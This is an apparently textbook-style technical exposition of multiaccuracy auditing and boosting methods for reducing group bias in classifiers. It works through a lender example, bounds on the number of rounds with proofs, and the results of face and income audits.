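The overshoot occurs because each test in this example has a fixed size, however small the remaining error is. A regression auditor returns the predicted residual instead, so its corrections shrink as the scores improve. With η = 1, the first correction from the one-split tree raises S to 0.344 and lowers the others to 0.417. The lender would also need a smaller α, because the tree's predictions are small. Kim and colleagues used η = 1 with decision trees on the income data, and the loop stopped after 50 rounds.

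The face audits used the slope of the cross-entropy loss instead of the plain residual. This slope is the residual divided by f(x)(1 − f(x)). The division helps because a small change in the log-odds changes the score by only about f(x)(1 − f(x)) times as much, or roughly a fifth as much at a score of 0.30. For the lender, the slope averages −0.95 in S and +0.091 among the others. One correction with η = 1 moves the score to 0.526 in S and 0.400 among the others, and the next audit passes. The face audits took seven rounds on LFW+a and five on the parliamentary portraits.

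### How the loop differs from gradient boosting

Gradient boosting, a standard way to train a predictor on tabular data, uses nearly the same loop. It usually starts from a constant, such as the overall repayment rate. In each round it fits a small tree to the residuals, subtracts a fraction of the tree's output from the logarithm of the odds, and repeats, often hundreds of times.

Multiaccuracy Boost starts from a trained model that may have learned from far more data than the auditor has. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs, while Kim and colleagues' audit set had only 855 parliamentary portraits. That is too few to learn gender recognition from scratch, but it can be enough to learn where an existing classifier goes wrong. With so few examples the auditor has to be simple, so the method relies on the original model to capture any complicated patterns.

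The stopping rules also differ. Developers usually stop gradient boosting after a preset number of rounds, or when the average loss on held-out data no longer falls. Neither rule checks performance on particular groups. Multiaccuracy Boost stops when the auditor searches the final predictor and finds nothing above α, so the last audit serves as a certificate. The certificate's reliability is limited by the quality of the auditor and the sample, and a developer who halts the loop early does not get one.

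Ye and Li simulated outcomes from five continuous features and two yes-or-no features that stood for gender and ethnicity. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a linear model. Over 50 repetitions, the forest was often more accurate overall but could still have larger biases within the groups, so average performance is not enough to judge a model. The linear model had an advantage because least squares makes the residuals on the training data uncorrelated with every feature it uses, including gender and ethnicity. When Ye and Li removed these two features, the linear model's group biases grew.

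The linear model's advantage is an example of a general link between minimizing a loss and multiaccuracy. If a test still correlates with the residual, adding a small multiple of it to the predictor, with the right sign, lowers the squared error. So a predictor that no such addition can improve must be multiaccurate for those tests. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, prove a version of this for a loop that adds multiples of the tests directly to the score and stops when the squared error falls by less than a set amount. By the same logic, gradient boosting would become multiaccurate for its own trees if it reached the minimum of its loss, but in practice developers stop well before then to avoid overfitting.

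### What the final model consists of

The final model is the original predictor plus a stored list of corrections. Each entry in the list contains a function h and the region to which it applies. To score a new applicant, the lender calls f₀, takes the logarithm of the odds, subtracts ηh(x) for every entry whose region includes the applicant, and converts the result back to a score:

log odds of final score = log odds of f₀(x) − η × (sum of the h(x) that apply).

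Suppose the lender's original model gives a new member of S a score of 0.45. The list has five entries that are −1 on S, so the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.5. The final score is 0.574, which changes the prediction from default to repayment.

The list takes up little space, because fifty trees of depth 5 have at most 1,600 end groups in total, each with one number. But the lender still needs the original model and the features that the auditor used for every new applicant. For photographs, this means running the autoencoder on each new image. If the vendor replaces the model, the old corrections won't match the new model's errors, and the lender has to audit again.

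In Kim and colleagues' version, the order of the entries does not matter, because f₀ alone determines the regions. Ye and Li also describe a version that re-sorts people into score ranges each round by their current scores. The lender then has to apply the corrections in their original order, because each one can change which later ones apply.

A sum of simple corrections can express more than any one of them, as 50 trees together can distinguish far more groups than one tree. Ye and Li show that if the loop keeps running with unlimited data, it approaches the predictor closest to the best possible one among all those reachable by adding such sums to the original. Distance here is measured in a way that matches the loss. At that point, the residual is uncorrelated with every sum of corrections as well as with each correction alone. With limited data, later rounds increasingly fit noise, so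 removing more of the measured bias can increase the overall error. Ye and Li therefore regard choosing when to stop as central to the method.

### Correcting the errors in one step

*Kernel Multiaccuracy* (Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the loop with a single correction. The auditor uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two people's features are. The usual kernel equals 1 when the features are identical and falls toward 0 as they become less alike. For a new applicant, the auditor multiplies the residual of each person in the audit set by that person's similarity to the applicant, then averages the products. The average is large and positive if the model scored similar people too high.

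The test class contains all functions that can be built from the kernel, up to a fixed limit on their size. The class is infinite and includes many curved and irregular patterns, but it doesn't have to be searched, because Long and colleagues show that the similarity-weighted average is, apart from a scaling factor, the function in the class that correlates most with the residual. They subtract a multiple of this average from the original scores, then set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. They try different multiples on separate data and use the smallest that brings the error below a target.

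Long and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with four prediction tasks, two states for each task, and four kinds of original model. In most cases the corrected model met the target of 0.01 on new data. The corrections did not noticeably worsen the scores' ranking of people by their chance of the outcome, and in some cases improved it. Multiaccuracy error was generally no higher than with an iterative version of Kim and colleagues' method. But Long and colleagues measured this error with the same kernel class that their method corrects for, and they acknowledge that the other methods may do better on other classes.

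One step is not always enough. Long and colleagues write that it removes the multiaccuracy error completely when the tests are linear functions of the features, but the condition they derive also requires the features to be uncorrelated and equally large on average. The lender's data do not meet this condition. With two yes-or-no features, one for membership in S and one for everyone else, two applicants have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. The weighted average is 0.10 × (−0.20) = −0.02 for members of S and 0.90 × 0.0222 = +0.02 for the others. Subtracting ten times this average from the scores gives S the correct score of 0.50 but lowers the others to 0.222. Subtracting it once lowers the others to 0.402 but raises S only to 0.32. No multiple brings both groups within the tolerance of 0.01.

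The trouble in this example is that the weighted average mixes up the size of a bias with the number of people it affects. Ridge regression separates the two. Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller (2025), in *Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient*, fit one ridge regression to the residuals of any initial model and subtract its predictions. The regression chooses weights β for a list of features φ(x) so as to minimize

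sum of (residual − β·φ(x))² + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. In the lender example with λ = 10, the penalty slightly shrinks the mean residual of each group, to −20/(100 + 10) = −0.182 for S and 20/(900 + 10) = 0.022 for the others. Subtracting these values gives scores of 0.482 and 0.400, close to the correct 0.50 and 0.40.

Bruns-Smith and colleagues prove that this step multiplies the measured multiaccuracy error by at most the largest value of λ/(λ + σ²). The error is the largest correlation between the residuals and any weighted sum of the features whose weights are limited in size. The values σ² are the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the table of features with one row per person, and they measure how much data there is along each independent direction of the features. For the lender, they are the group sizes, 100 and 900, so the largest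 factor is 10/(10 + 100), or one eleventh. The test on S falls by this factor, from 0.02 to 0.0018. For a group of ten people, the factor would be one half.

A smaller λ removes more of the measured error but lets the regression fit more noise. The factor applies only to the examples used in the regression. A separate bound covers the whole population and tightens as the sample grows.

Bruns-Smith and colleagues use the method to estimate averages for populations whose outcomes they have not observed. In their example, a researcher has health outcomes from New York but wants the average for Raleigh, where only people's features are known. The researcher can weight each New Yorker by how much more common people with the same features are in Raleigh than in New York. If people with the same features have the same average outcome in both cities, the average error in Raleigh equals the New York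 average of weight times residual. This is the expression in the definition of multiaccuracy, with the weight as the test. A predictor that is multiaccurate for a class containing these weights therefore has a small bias in Raleigh, and in every other city whose weights are in the class.

Bruns-Smith and colleagues prove that, in large samples and with a good enough initial model, ridge boosting provides this broad protection while still attaining the lowest variance that standard statistical theory allows for each estimate. In simulations with three target populations, the 95 percent confidence intervals from an ordinary kernel regression contained the true value too rarely. After one boosting step, they contained it about 95 percent of the time once the sample size reached about 300.

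They also applied the method to the 2018 American Community Survey to estimate average income at each age from 65 to 89, with the mix of education, race and marital status held fixed. One boosted model produced all 25 estimates, whereas the usual approach fits a separate correction for each age. In the ordinary regression, income fell by about $11,000 over this range, while the boosted estimates were much flatter. The flatter profile agrees better with an economic model of pension income, though the true averages are unknown. The method protects only against differences between populations that its chosen features can express.

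## How many rounds are needed

Every round adds a stored correction to the model and uses up labeled examples, so a lender will want to know in advance how many rounds to expect. Kim and colleagues prove that the loop stops after at most

16 × (initial loss) / α²

rounds, where the initial loss is the average cross-entropy loss of the original predictor. Their proof treats this loss as a budget. Each correction spends at least a fixed amount of it, and the budget can't fall below zero. Computer scientists call this a potential argument.

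### What one correction does to the loss

A person's odds are q = f/(1 − f). The person's loss is log(1 + q) − y·log q, which equals −log f if the event happened and −log(1 − f) if it did not. A correction replaces q with q·exp(−ηh). Four steps show how much this lowers the loss.

1. Subtracting the new loss from the old one gives −ηhy − log(R), where R = (1 + q·exp(−ηh)) / (1 + q).
2. Because q/(1 + q) is the score f, the ratio R equals 1 + f·(exp(−ηh) − 1).
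3. For any u between −1 and 1, exp(u) is at most 1 + u + u². Setting u = −ηh shows that R is at most 1 − f·(ηh − η²h²).
4. Since −log(1 − t) is at least t, the term −log(R) is at least f·(ηh − η²h²). The score f is at most 1, so this is at least ηhf − η²h².

Putting the pieces together, one person's loss falls by at least

ηh(f − y) − η²h².

For a member of S with a score of 0.30, a correction of h = −1 with a step size of 0.1 raises the score to 0.321. If the applicant repays, the loss falls from 1.204 to 1.135, a drop of 0.069, which is more than the formula's minimum of 0.06. If the applicant defaults, the loss rises by 0.031, which is less than the formula's maximum of 0.04. Half the members of S repay, so the drops in loss outweigh the rises.

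Averaging over the population, and using the fact that h is never larger than 1 in size, gives the inequality on which everything else rests:

drop in average loss ≥ η·E[h(f − y)] − η².

The first term is the step size η times the auditor's finding. The second penalizes the length of the step and grows with the square of η. If the finding is positive, the first term is therefore larger than the second whenever η is small enough.

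### Adding up the rounds

The lender can only estimate the true average E[h(f − y)] from a batch of examples. Kim and colleagues assume that each estimate is within α/4 of the true average, and in their proof the loop makes a correction whenever the estimate is at least 3α/4. The true average is therefore at least α/2 at every correction. When the loop stops, the estimate is below 3α/4, so the true average is below α, as multiaccuracy requires.

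A finding of α/2 guarantees that the average loss drops by at least η·α/2 − η². This guaranteed drop is largest at η = α/4, where it equals α²/8 − α²/16 = α²/16. The average loss can never be negative, so the number of such drops is at most 16 times the initial loss divided by α².

The α is squared because a weak finding limits both the gain per unit of step and the length of the step. If the step were longer, the penalty would cancel the gain. Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the bound.

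The argument applies however the original model was made. A predictor that gives everyone a score of 0.50 has a loss of 0.693, so the bound is about 11/α² rounds. A deliberately wrong predictor that gives 0.99 to everyone who will default and 0.01 to everyone who will repay has a loss of 4.6. Its bound is about 74/α², less than seven times as large. The exception is a predictor that gives someone a score of exactly 0 or 1 and is wrong, because its loss is infinite and the bound no longer limits the number of rounds.

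The limit on rounds holds whether the function h comes from a tree, a formula or a guess, as long as its values lie between −1 and 1 and its correlation with the residual is real. Kim and colleagues note that any such finding is enough to make progress. A poor auditor may end the loop too early, but it cannot make the loop run past the limit. The limit also does not depend on the size of the test class, so it is the same for an auditor that searches a million subgroups as for one that searches four, although a larger class needs more data for accurate estimates.

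### The bound and the lender's six rounds

The lender's predictor has an average loss of 0.780 in S and 0.674 among the other 900 applicants, or 0.685 overall. With α = 0.01, the bound is 16 × 0.685 / 0.0001, or about 110,000 rounds, while the loop in the running example took six.

| How the rounds are counted | Step size | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from the whole initial loss | 0.0025 | about 110,000 |
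| Bound from the removable loss | 0.0025 | about 1,540 |
| Actual count with the proof's step size | 0.0025 | 196 |
| Actual count with a larger step | 0.1 | 6 |
| Actual count with a step fitted to each finding | 0.80, then 0.09 | 2 |

Most of the excess comes from assuming that the loss could fall to zero. The lender's files don't show which half of S will repay, so no predictor could bring the loss near zero. Even the correct scores of 0.50 and 0.40 have an average loss of 0.675, so corrections to the two groups can remove only 0.0096 in total, 0.0087 of it in S. Dividing 0.0096 by the guaranteed drop of 0.00000625 gives about 1,540 rounds. Ye and Li's version of the bound likewise uses the initial loss minus the loss that the loop would approach if it ran forever. This refinement is hard to use in advance, because a lender can measure the initial loss but doesn't know how much of it is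 unavoidable.

The actual count at the same step size is 196, for two reasons. First, the loop stops once both biases are within tolerance, which leaves 0.0022 of the removable loss in place. Second, each correction removes about six times the guaranteed amount. The guarantee assumes a finding of only 0.005, to allow for estimates that are off by α/4, but in the example the estimates are exact and the findings lie between 0.01 and 0.02. The guarantee also includes the full penalty of η², as if the correction moved everybody's score by the maximum. A correction to S moves the scores of only a tenth of the population, and the true penalty is about a hundredth of η².

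The number of rounds drops from 196 to six mainly because the steps are larger, since the log-odds in S must rise by 0.44 in either case. Similarly, in Ye and Li's simulations, their loop reached its lowest error at nearly the same total step length over a range of step sizes. The number of rounds is therefore hard to interpret without the step size.

The final inequality in the proof gives no support to a step of 0.1. It promises a "drop" of 0.1 × 0.02 − 0.01 = −0.008, which would permit the loss to rise. But the penalty in that inequality is larger than it has to be. As a function of the log-odds, the loss has a second derivative of f(1 − f), which is never above 1/4, and a Taylor expansion then gives

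drop in average loss ≥ η·E[h(f − y)] − η²·E[h²]/8.

For the first correction to S, the right side is 0.002 − 0.000125, and for the correction to the others it is 0.002 − 0.001125. Both are positive, so the loss had to fall. At η = 0.5, the right side for the others is 0.010 − 0.028, which is negative, and at this step size their scores jumped back and forth without end.

The sharper formula also gives the best step size. Ye and Li make the step proportional to the finding and divide it by the average square of h. For the cross-entropy loss, this gives η = 4·E[h(f − y)]/E[h²], which is 0.80 for S and 0.09 for the others. One correction for each group brings their scores to 0.488 and 0.401, so the lender finishes in two rounds. With exact estimates, each such step reduces the loss by at least 2α². This lowers the bound derived from the removable loss to 48 rounds, so a good part of the factor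 of 16 comes from convenient algebra and caution about sampling error.

### Rounds in experiments

Kim and colleagues' loop stopped after seven rounds on the LFW+a faces, five on the parliamentary portraits and 50 on the income data. The bound does not help predict these numbers. If a model starts with a loss of 0.4, for example, the formula gives 50 rounds only at a tolerance of α = 0.36 and seven only at α = 0.96. A person's residual is never larger in size than their loss, so no test of this model could score above 0.4, and an audit with a tolerance of 0.96 would pass it whatever its biases.

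The experiments also don't use the proof's step size. The income audit used η = 1, which was safe because its regression trees return predicted residuals instead of tests of a fixed size. For such a tree, E[h(f − y)] equals E[h²] on the examples used to fit it. The sharper inequality with η = 1 then guarantees that the loss on those examples falls by at least 7/8 of the finding, so the number of rounds is at most 8/7 times the initial loss divided by α, rather than α². For a model with an initial loss of 0.4 and a tolerance of about 0.009, the limit is 50 rounds.

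The square effectively remains, because the same α is a looser standard for a tree with small predictions than for a full-size test.

These guarantees apply to the loss on the audit data or, with fresh and sufficiently large batches, to the loss in the population. When the loop reuses a small sample, the loss on that sample keeps falling even after the corrections start to fit noise. In practice, this overfitting often limits the number of useful rounds. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, tested a related loop that aims at multicalibration and fits 100 small trees per round. Error on held-out data was lowest within two rounds on three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and at around round six on two datasets with more than 20,000. Five datasets are few, but the pattern fits their theory that the useful number of rounds grows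 with the sample. The software described in *MCGrad* (2025) runs the same kind of loop and stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls.

### Whether 1/α² can be improved

The dependence on 1/α² dates from the method's origin in the 2009 theorem of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, whose simulator combines on the order of 1/α² tests, as *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for an auditor that learns from examples. On the order of 1/α² calls to such a learner are enough to make a predictor multiaccurate.

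Casacuberta and colleagues track the squared error instead of the cross-entropy, which makes the proof shorter. Suppose the finding is at least α, and subtract αh directly from the scores. The average of (f − y)² changes by

−2α·E[h(f − y)] + α²·E[h²],

which is at most −2α² + α² = −α². The squared error of scores between 0 and 1 cannot start above 1, so the loop makes at most 1/α² corrections. If a correction pushes a score below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearest limit only brings it closer to the outcome. The lender's initial squared error is 0.245, for a bound of about 2,450 rounds. This version assumes exact estimates, and most of its advantage over 110,000 comes from that and from tighter algebra. With exact estimates and the best step, the cross-entropy argument gives about 3,400. What the squared error does add is a finite bound for predictors that give scores of exactly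 0 or 1.

In general, no proof can improve much on this bound. *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (2018), a paper in cryptography, shows that a simulator must in some cases be about 1/α² times as complex as the tests it has to pass, if it uses them only as black boxes and meets one further mild restriction. Dwork and Tankala restate this as a requirement that such a simulator call functions from the test class on the order of 1/α² times. The corrected predictor of Kim and colleagues is a simulator of this kind when the auditor returns members of the class, and it makes one call for each round. Some combinations of outcomes and tests therefore force the loop to run for on the order of 1/α² rounds. The lender's two groups are evidently not among them, and a faster guarantee has to assume something that rules out these hard cases.

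### A faster guarantee for an auditor that learns the gradient

Kim and colleagues prove a second bound for an auditor that predicts the slope, or gradient, of the loss instead of the residual. The derivative of one person's loss with respect to the score is

1 / (1 − f − y).

The gradient equals −1/f if the event happened and 1/(1 − f) if it did not. For an applicant with a score of 0.30, the gradient is −3.33 if they repay and +1.43 if they default. Its absolute value is always at least 1.

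The auditor looks for the function h in its class that comes closest to the gradient in average squared distance. It considers only functions that satisfy

E[h²] ≤ L × (current loss),

where L is a constant fixed in advance. If the loss is already at most α, or if even the best h fits the gradient too poorly, the auditor returns zero and the loop ends.

The proof has three steps:

1. Write g for the gradient and r for the residual f − y. The loss is a convex function of the score, so E[g·r] is at least as large as the current loss.
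2. The auditor accepts h only if E[(h − g)²] is at most half of E[g·r]²/E[r²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, replacing g with h then lowers the correlation with r by at most a factor of 1/√2 of its value. What remains is at least 0.29 of E[g·r], and so more than a quarter of the current loss.
3. The inequality for one correction, with the cap on E[h²], guarantees a drop of at least (η/4 − η²L) × (current loss). At η = 1/(8L), this is the current loss divided by 64L.

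(Kim and colleagues' own derivation of the quarter in step 2 takes a longer route and at one point applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the wrong direction. The shorter argument gives the same constant.)

The loss thus shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 1/(64L) in every round, and it falls to α within about

64L × log(initial loss / α)

rounds. Progress in the slower bound is a fixed amount per round, whereas here it is a fixed percentage. Once the loss is at most α, the predictor is also multiaccurate at tolerance α, because the average size of the residual is no larger than the loss.

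L limits how large the auditor's correction can be relative to the remaining loss. A small L keeps corrections modest, so the loop can take long steps. But the cap on E[h²] shrinks with the loss, while the gradient never gets smaller than 1, so an h that fits well enough to be accepted must have an average square of at least 0.086. L must therefore be at least 0.086 divided by the current loss. To reach a loss of α, the lender needs an L of at least 0.086/α, which makes the number of rounds grow roughly as 1/α rather than logarithmically. The table compares the two bounds for a classifier with an initial loss of 0.3, using the smallest L that could work.

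| Target α | Smallest possible L | Gradient bound | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 60 | 480 |
| 0.01 | 8.6 | 1,900 | 48,000 |
| 0.001 | 86 | 31,000 | 4,800,000 |

The gradient bound is still far lower, but it holds only if the auditor can predict the gradient from a person's features alone, with a squared error of at most about half the gradient's average square. This is demanding because the gradient depends on the outcome. The features must nearly determine the outcome, at least for the people who contribute most to the gradient.

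The lender's data fail this test in the first round. No function of the file can do better than predicting the average gradient in each group, which is −0.95 in S and +0.09 among the others. That leaves 98 percent of the gradient's average square unexplained, and the auditor accepts at most 50 percent. The auditor therefore returns zero, and the loop ends with the scores in S still 0.20 too low. In this case, stopping shows only that the gradient was too hard to learn, not that the scores are multiaccurate. The loop could not have reached the target anyway, because no predictor can get the lender's loss below 0.675.

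Recognizing gender in photographs suits the condition better, because the photograph largely determines the answer. Kim and colleagues used a variant of this auditor for their face audits, which may help explain why those audits took so few rounds. But the comparison with the 50 rounds on incomes is loose, because the data, the learner and the regression target all differed. The gradient can also be a useful target where the guarantee does not apply, as in the running example, where one correction with η = 1 was enough.

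Ye and Li prove a logarithmic bound on the number of rounds, measuring only the removable loss. They require the auditor to find a correction whose correlation with the residual, divided by the correction's root-mean-square size, is at least a fraction κ of the best that any sum of corrections could achieve. They also require the loss to be curved enough that a large removable loss always comes with a large correlation. Squared error is curved enough everywhere, and for it they prove that each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − κ²/4 of the removable loss. Cross-entropy loss flattens out as scores approach 0 or 1, so Haimovich and colleagues have to assume that the log-odds stay within limits to get enough curvature.

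The bound on the number of rounds can also depend on the number of subgroups. Suppose k equal-sized, non-overlapping groups all have the same bias, and the auditor can correct only one group at a time. The best sum of corrections fixes all the groups at once, and a correction to a single group achieves 1/√k of that sum's correlation. With κ = 1/√k, the removable loss shrinks by only 1/(4k) of its value per round, so the bound grows in proportion to k. A decision tree that separates the groups can correct them all in the same round, which keeps κ close to 1.

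## What passing the audit says about error within a group

When the loop stops, the auditor can find no test that scores above α. This limits the bias in a group, which is the gap between the group's average score and the share of its members who have the outcome. It does not directly limit the group's error rate, which is how often the rounded scores are wrong.

### How much bias a small group can keep

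A test that is 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere scores the group's share γ times its average residual. If the class contains this test and its negative, multiaccuracy therefore guarantees that

|average residual in the group| ≤ α/γ.

| Group's share of the population | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5% | no limit | 0.20 | 0.02 |
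| 2% | no limit | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1% | no limit | no limit | 0.10 |

The table shows "no limit" where α/γ is 1 or more, because no residual is larger than 1. With α = 0.01, a predictor can score 1 percent of the population at 0, even though all of them repay, and still pass.

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that the guarantee has to weaken for small groups, which contain few examples, if the method is to work with a reasonable amount of data. But it need not weaken this quickly. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, define multiaccuracy with a limit of ε/√γ on the bias within a group, where ε is the tolerance and γ is the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the population and a tolerance of 0.01, this allows a bias of 0.10 instead of 1. The square root matches the rate at which sampling error shrinks,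 since the error in an average over n people is proportional to 1/√n.

### Unbiased scores can still be wrong

In the running example, the best possible score for members of S is 0.50, which has no bias. But rounding it gives everyone in S the same prediction, which is wrong for half of them. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) calls accuracy on average "a very weak requirement" and gives an example in which a constant score of 1/2 satisfies even perfect multicalibration.

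The lender cannot avoid the errors in S, but a predictor can also pass the audit while making errors that are easy to avoid. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can easily be adapted to loans. Each file has three yes-or-no fields, for a steady job, savings and a guarantor. Each field is "yes" for half of the applicants, independently of the others, and an applicant repays exactly when at least two are "yes". The model applies this rule but with the guarantor field reversed. The auditor sees only the job and savings fields.

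| Job and savings | Share of applicants | Share who repay | Average score | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 25% | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| Both "no" | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| One of each | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |

When job and savings differ, the guarantor decides the outcome, and the model is wrong about every one of these applicants. But its average score for them is correct, and every test based on job and savings gives exactly zero, so the model passes at any tolerance even though the auditor could have described the misclassified group precisely. Adjusting the scores afterwards does not help, because half of the applicants with a score of 1 repay, and so do half of those with a score of 0. A lender who ignored the model and asked only about a steady job would be right 75 percent of the time.

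### When low bias does mean few errors

Kim and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy limits the error rate in a group if the class contains a test that nearly matches the outcomes there. Let the "label test" of a group S be −1 for members who have the outcome, +1 for members who do not, and 0 for everyone outside S. Their Proposition 1 assumes that S makes up at least a share γ of the population and that some test c in the class differs from the label test by at most τ on average over the whole population. If the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α, then

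error rate in S ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ.

The proof has three steps:

1. For each member of S, the label test times the residual equals the size of the residual. If the outcome happens, the product is −(f − 1) = 1 − f, and if it does not, the product is f. Positive and negative residuals therefore cannot cancel.
2. Rounding misclassifies a person only if the residual is at least 1/2 in size. The average of the product over the population is therefore at least half the share of people who are both in S and misclassified, or γ/2 times the error rate in S.
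3. Multiaccuracy limits the average for c to α. No residual is larger than 1, so replacing c with the label test changes this average by at most τ. Half of γ times the error rate is therefore at most α + τ.

A test that is +1 or −1 on S and 0 elsewhere may have the wrong sign for a fraction e of the group. It then differs from the label test by 2 for those people, so τ = 2eγ and the bound becomes 2α/γ + 4e. For a group that makes up 10 percent of the population and a tolerance of 0.001, the bound is 2 + 12 = 14 percent if the test is wrong for 3 percent of the group, and 42 percent if it is wrong for 10 percent. If the test is wrong for 25 percent or more, the bound exceeds 100 percent and gives no information about the error.

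The condition is realistic when the features nearly determine the answer, as when gender is recognized from features that a good neural network has extracted from photographs. It is unrealistic for the lender, because every test is wrong about half of S. It also fits income prediction poorly, since Kim and colleagues' corrected income model still misclassified 14.7 percent of people, and even a test that accurate would give a bound of at least 59 percent.

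Casacuberta and colleagues show that a multiaccurate predictor must do better than guessing if some test in the class is wrong for fewer than 25 percent of people, with a small allowance for α. A better proof could not raise this cutoff, because in the example with three fields, the question about a steady job is wrong for exactly 25 percent of people and the model is no better than a coin toss. They also show that if the predictor is calibrated too, its rounded scores are about as accurate as the best test in the class.

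Another approach is to target the error within each group from the start. Multi-group learning, as Balakrishnan and colleagues describe it, requires the average loss in every group to be close to the lowest that any model in a chosen comparison class achieves on that group. The model with the reversed field would fail this requirement if the comparison class contained the question about a steady job.

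### The do-no-harm theorem

A customer who corrects a purchased model also needs to know whether the corrections could damage predictions that were already good. Kim and colleagues' do-no-harm theorem gives a limit for any group S with a share of at least γ, provided that the auditor checks the group's test and its negative. If α ≤ βγ for some β, then

error rate in S after correction ≤ 3 × (error rate before) + 4β.

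The smallest β that satisfies the condition is α/γ, the bias that a group of this size can keep.

The proof splits S according to the original scores. Take first the members whom the original model scored above 1/2, and suppose they make up a fraction p of S. The model predicted "yes" for all of them, so its error rate among them, τ₁, is the fraction who do not have the outcome. The rest of the argument uses only the fact that the corrected predictor passes the audit in this region:

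1. The test that is −1 on S scores at most α in this region. The corrected scores of these members are therefore at most β/p too low on average.
2. Suppose the corrections push a member who has the outcome down to 1/2 or below. That person's score is now at least 1/2 too low. Scores that are too high can offset this only among members without the outcome, and their combined effect is at most τ₁.
3. The fraction of newly misclassified members is therefore at most 2(τ₁ + β/p). At worst, all the original mistakes remain as well, which brings the total to 3τ₁ + 2β/p.

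The same argument applies to the members scored at 1/2 or below. Averaging the two parts in proportion to their size gives three times the original error rate plus 4β.

The theorem would fail without the split. Suppose half the members of a group repay and the original model classifies every member correctly. A "corrected" predictor that gives everyone in the group 0.50 is unbiased over the whole group but misclassifies half of it. The split exposes the problem because everyone the original model scored above 1/2 repays, so 0.50 is far too low for them.

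If a group has an original error rate of 2 percent and a share of 10 percent, an audit with α = 0.001 gives β = 0.01. The error rate after correction is then at most 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 percent. A stricter tolerance can lower this limit, but not below 6 percent. The theorem is most useful for groups that the model already classifies almost perfectly. If the original error rate is a third or more, the limit is at least 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

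### What happened to men in the face audits

Kim and colleagues' corrections sharply reduced the error rate for women on both collections of faces, but raised it for men.

| Test photographs | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a | 23.1% | 11.3% | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Parliamentary portraits | 21.6% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The portraits are weak evidence of harm, since the test set had only about 230 men and mistakes rose from one to four. LFW+a provides stronger evidence. Among its 6,880 test photographs, mistakes on men rose from about 38 to about 174, while mistakes on women fell from about 334 to about 163. These figures imply that the overall error rate fell from 5.4 to 4.9 percent. Kim and colleagues report 4.1 percent for the corrected model, which is inconsistent with their results for men and women.

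Both increases are more than threefold, but the theorem's limit permits this because it includes the term 4β. On LFW+a, where men are 79 percent of the people, an increase from 0.7 to 3.2 percent is within the limit for any tolerance above about 0.002. However, the theorem may not strictly apply here. It assumes that the auditor can test for membership in the group, but "man" is the answer the classifier is trying to predict, and a linear formula over image features can only approximate that test. This may also explain the increase, because a correction that pushes scores toward "woman" for faces resembling the misclassified women will also move some men's scores across 1/2.

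Some of the harm was avoidable. When Kim and colleagues instead retrained the last two layers of the network on the same LFW+a audit data, women's error rate fell just as far, to 11.2 percent, while men's rose only to 1.9 percent. Retraining does require access to the inside of the model.

The theorem allows an error rate to triple and then adds a further allowance, so "limited harm" would be a more accurate name than "do no harm". Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and write that "we do not expect any increase to occur". No group they report on did worse in their other two experiments, which used income data and a simulated disease task. On the faces, men's error rates rose but stayed well below women's, and many people would accept that exchange. Before using a corrected model, a customer should still check the error rates of the groups that were doing well.

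Other correction methods can do much more harm. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) compares its own model with several others, including a correction method called PMC. On a bank-marketing dataset, PMC's accuracy was only 69.1 percent overall and 26.7 percent in one small group. The paper attributes this to PMC's aggressive multiplicative corrections.

### Adding accuracy as an explicit goal

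Small corrections in Kim and colleagues' loop lower the average loss, which helps protect overall accuracy. Methods that pursue only multiaccuracy can lack this protection. Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan (2026) study this problem in *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning*. In their setting, a system makes one forecast at a time and learns each outcome before making the next, and the population may change without warning.

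Their algorithm keeps a weight for each test and its negative, and increases the weight when recent forecasts have been biased in the direction that the test checks. For a new case, it adds up the weighted tests to get a number W, which is positive if recent forecasts for similar cases were too low. It then chooses the forecast p that makes the worst case of

W × (y − p)

as small as possible, whatever the outcome y turns out to be. This expression is a straight line in p, so the best choice is always at one end of the range: 1 if W is positive and 0 otherwise. Such forecasts can be right on average. If it rains on three days in ten, forecasting a 100 percent chance on three days and 0 percent on seven gives the correct total, even if the forecasts pick the wrong days. But they are of little use to anyone who has to make a decision.

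Kaur and colleagues therefore add a second goal, that the forecasts' loss should not exceed that of an existing base forecaster. With squared error as the loss, b as the base forecast and w as the weight on this goal, the best choice works out to

p = b + W/(2w),

or the nearest limit if this falls below 0 or above 1. For b = 0.30, W = 0.10 and w = 0.5, the forecast is 0.40, whereas the version without the accuracy goal would forecast 1. The new forecast is now a modest correction to the old one, and the correction gets smaller as the weight on accuracy grows.

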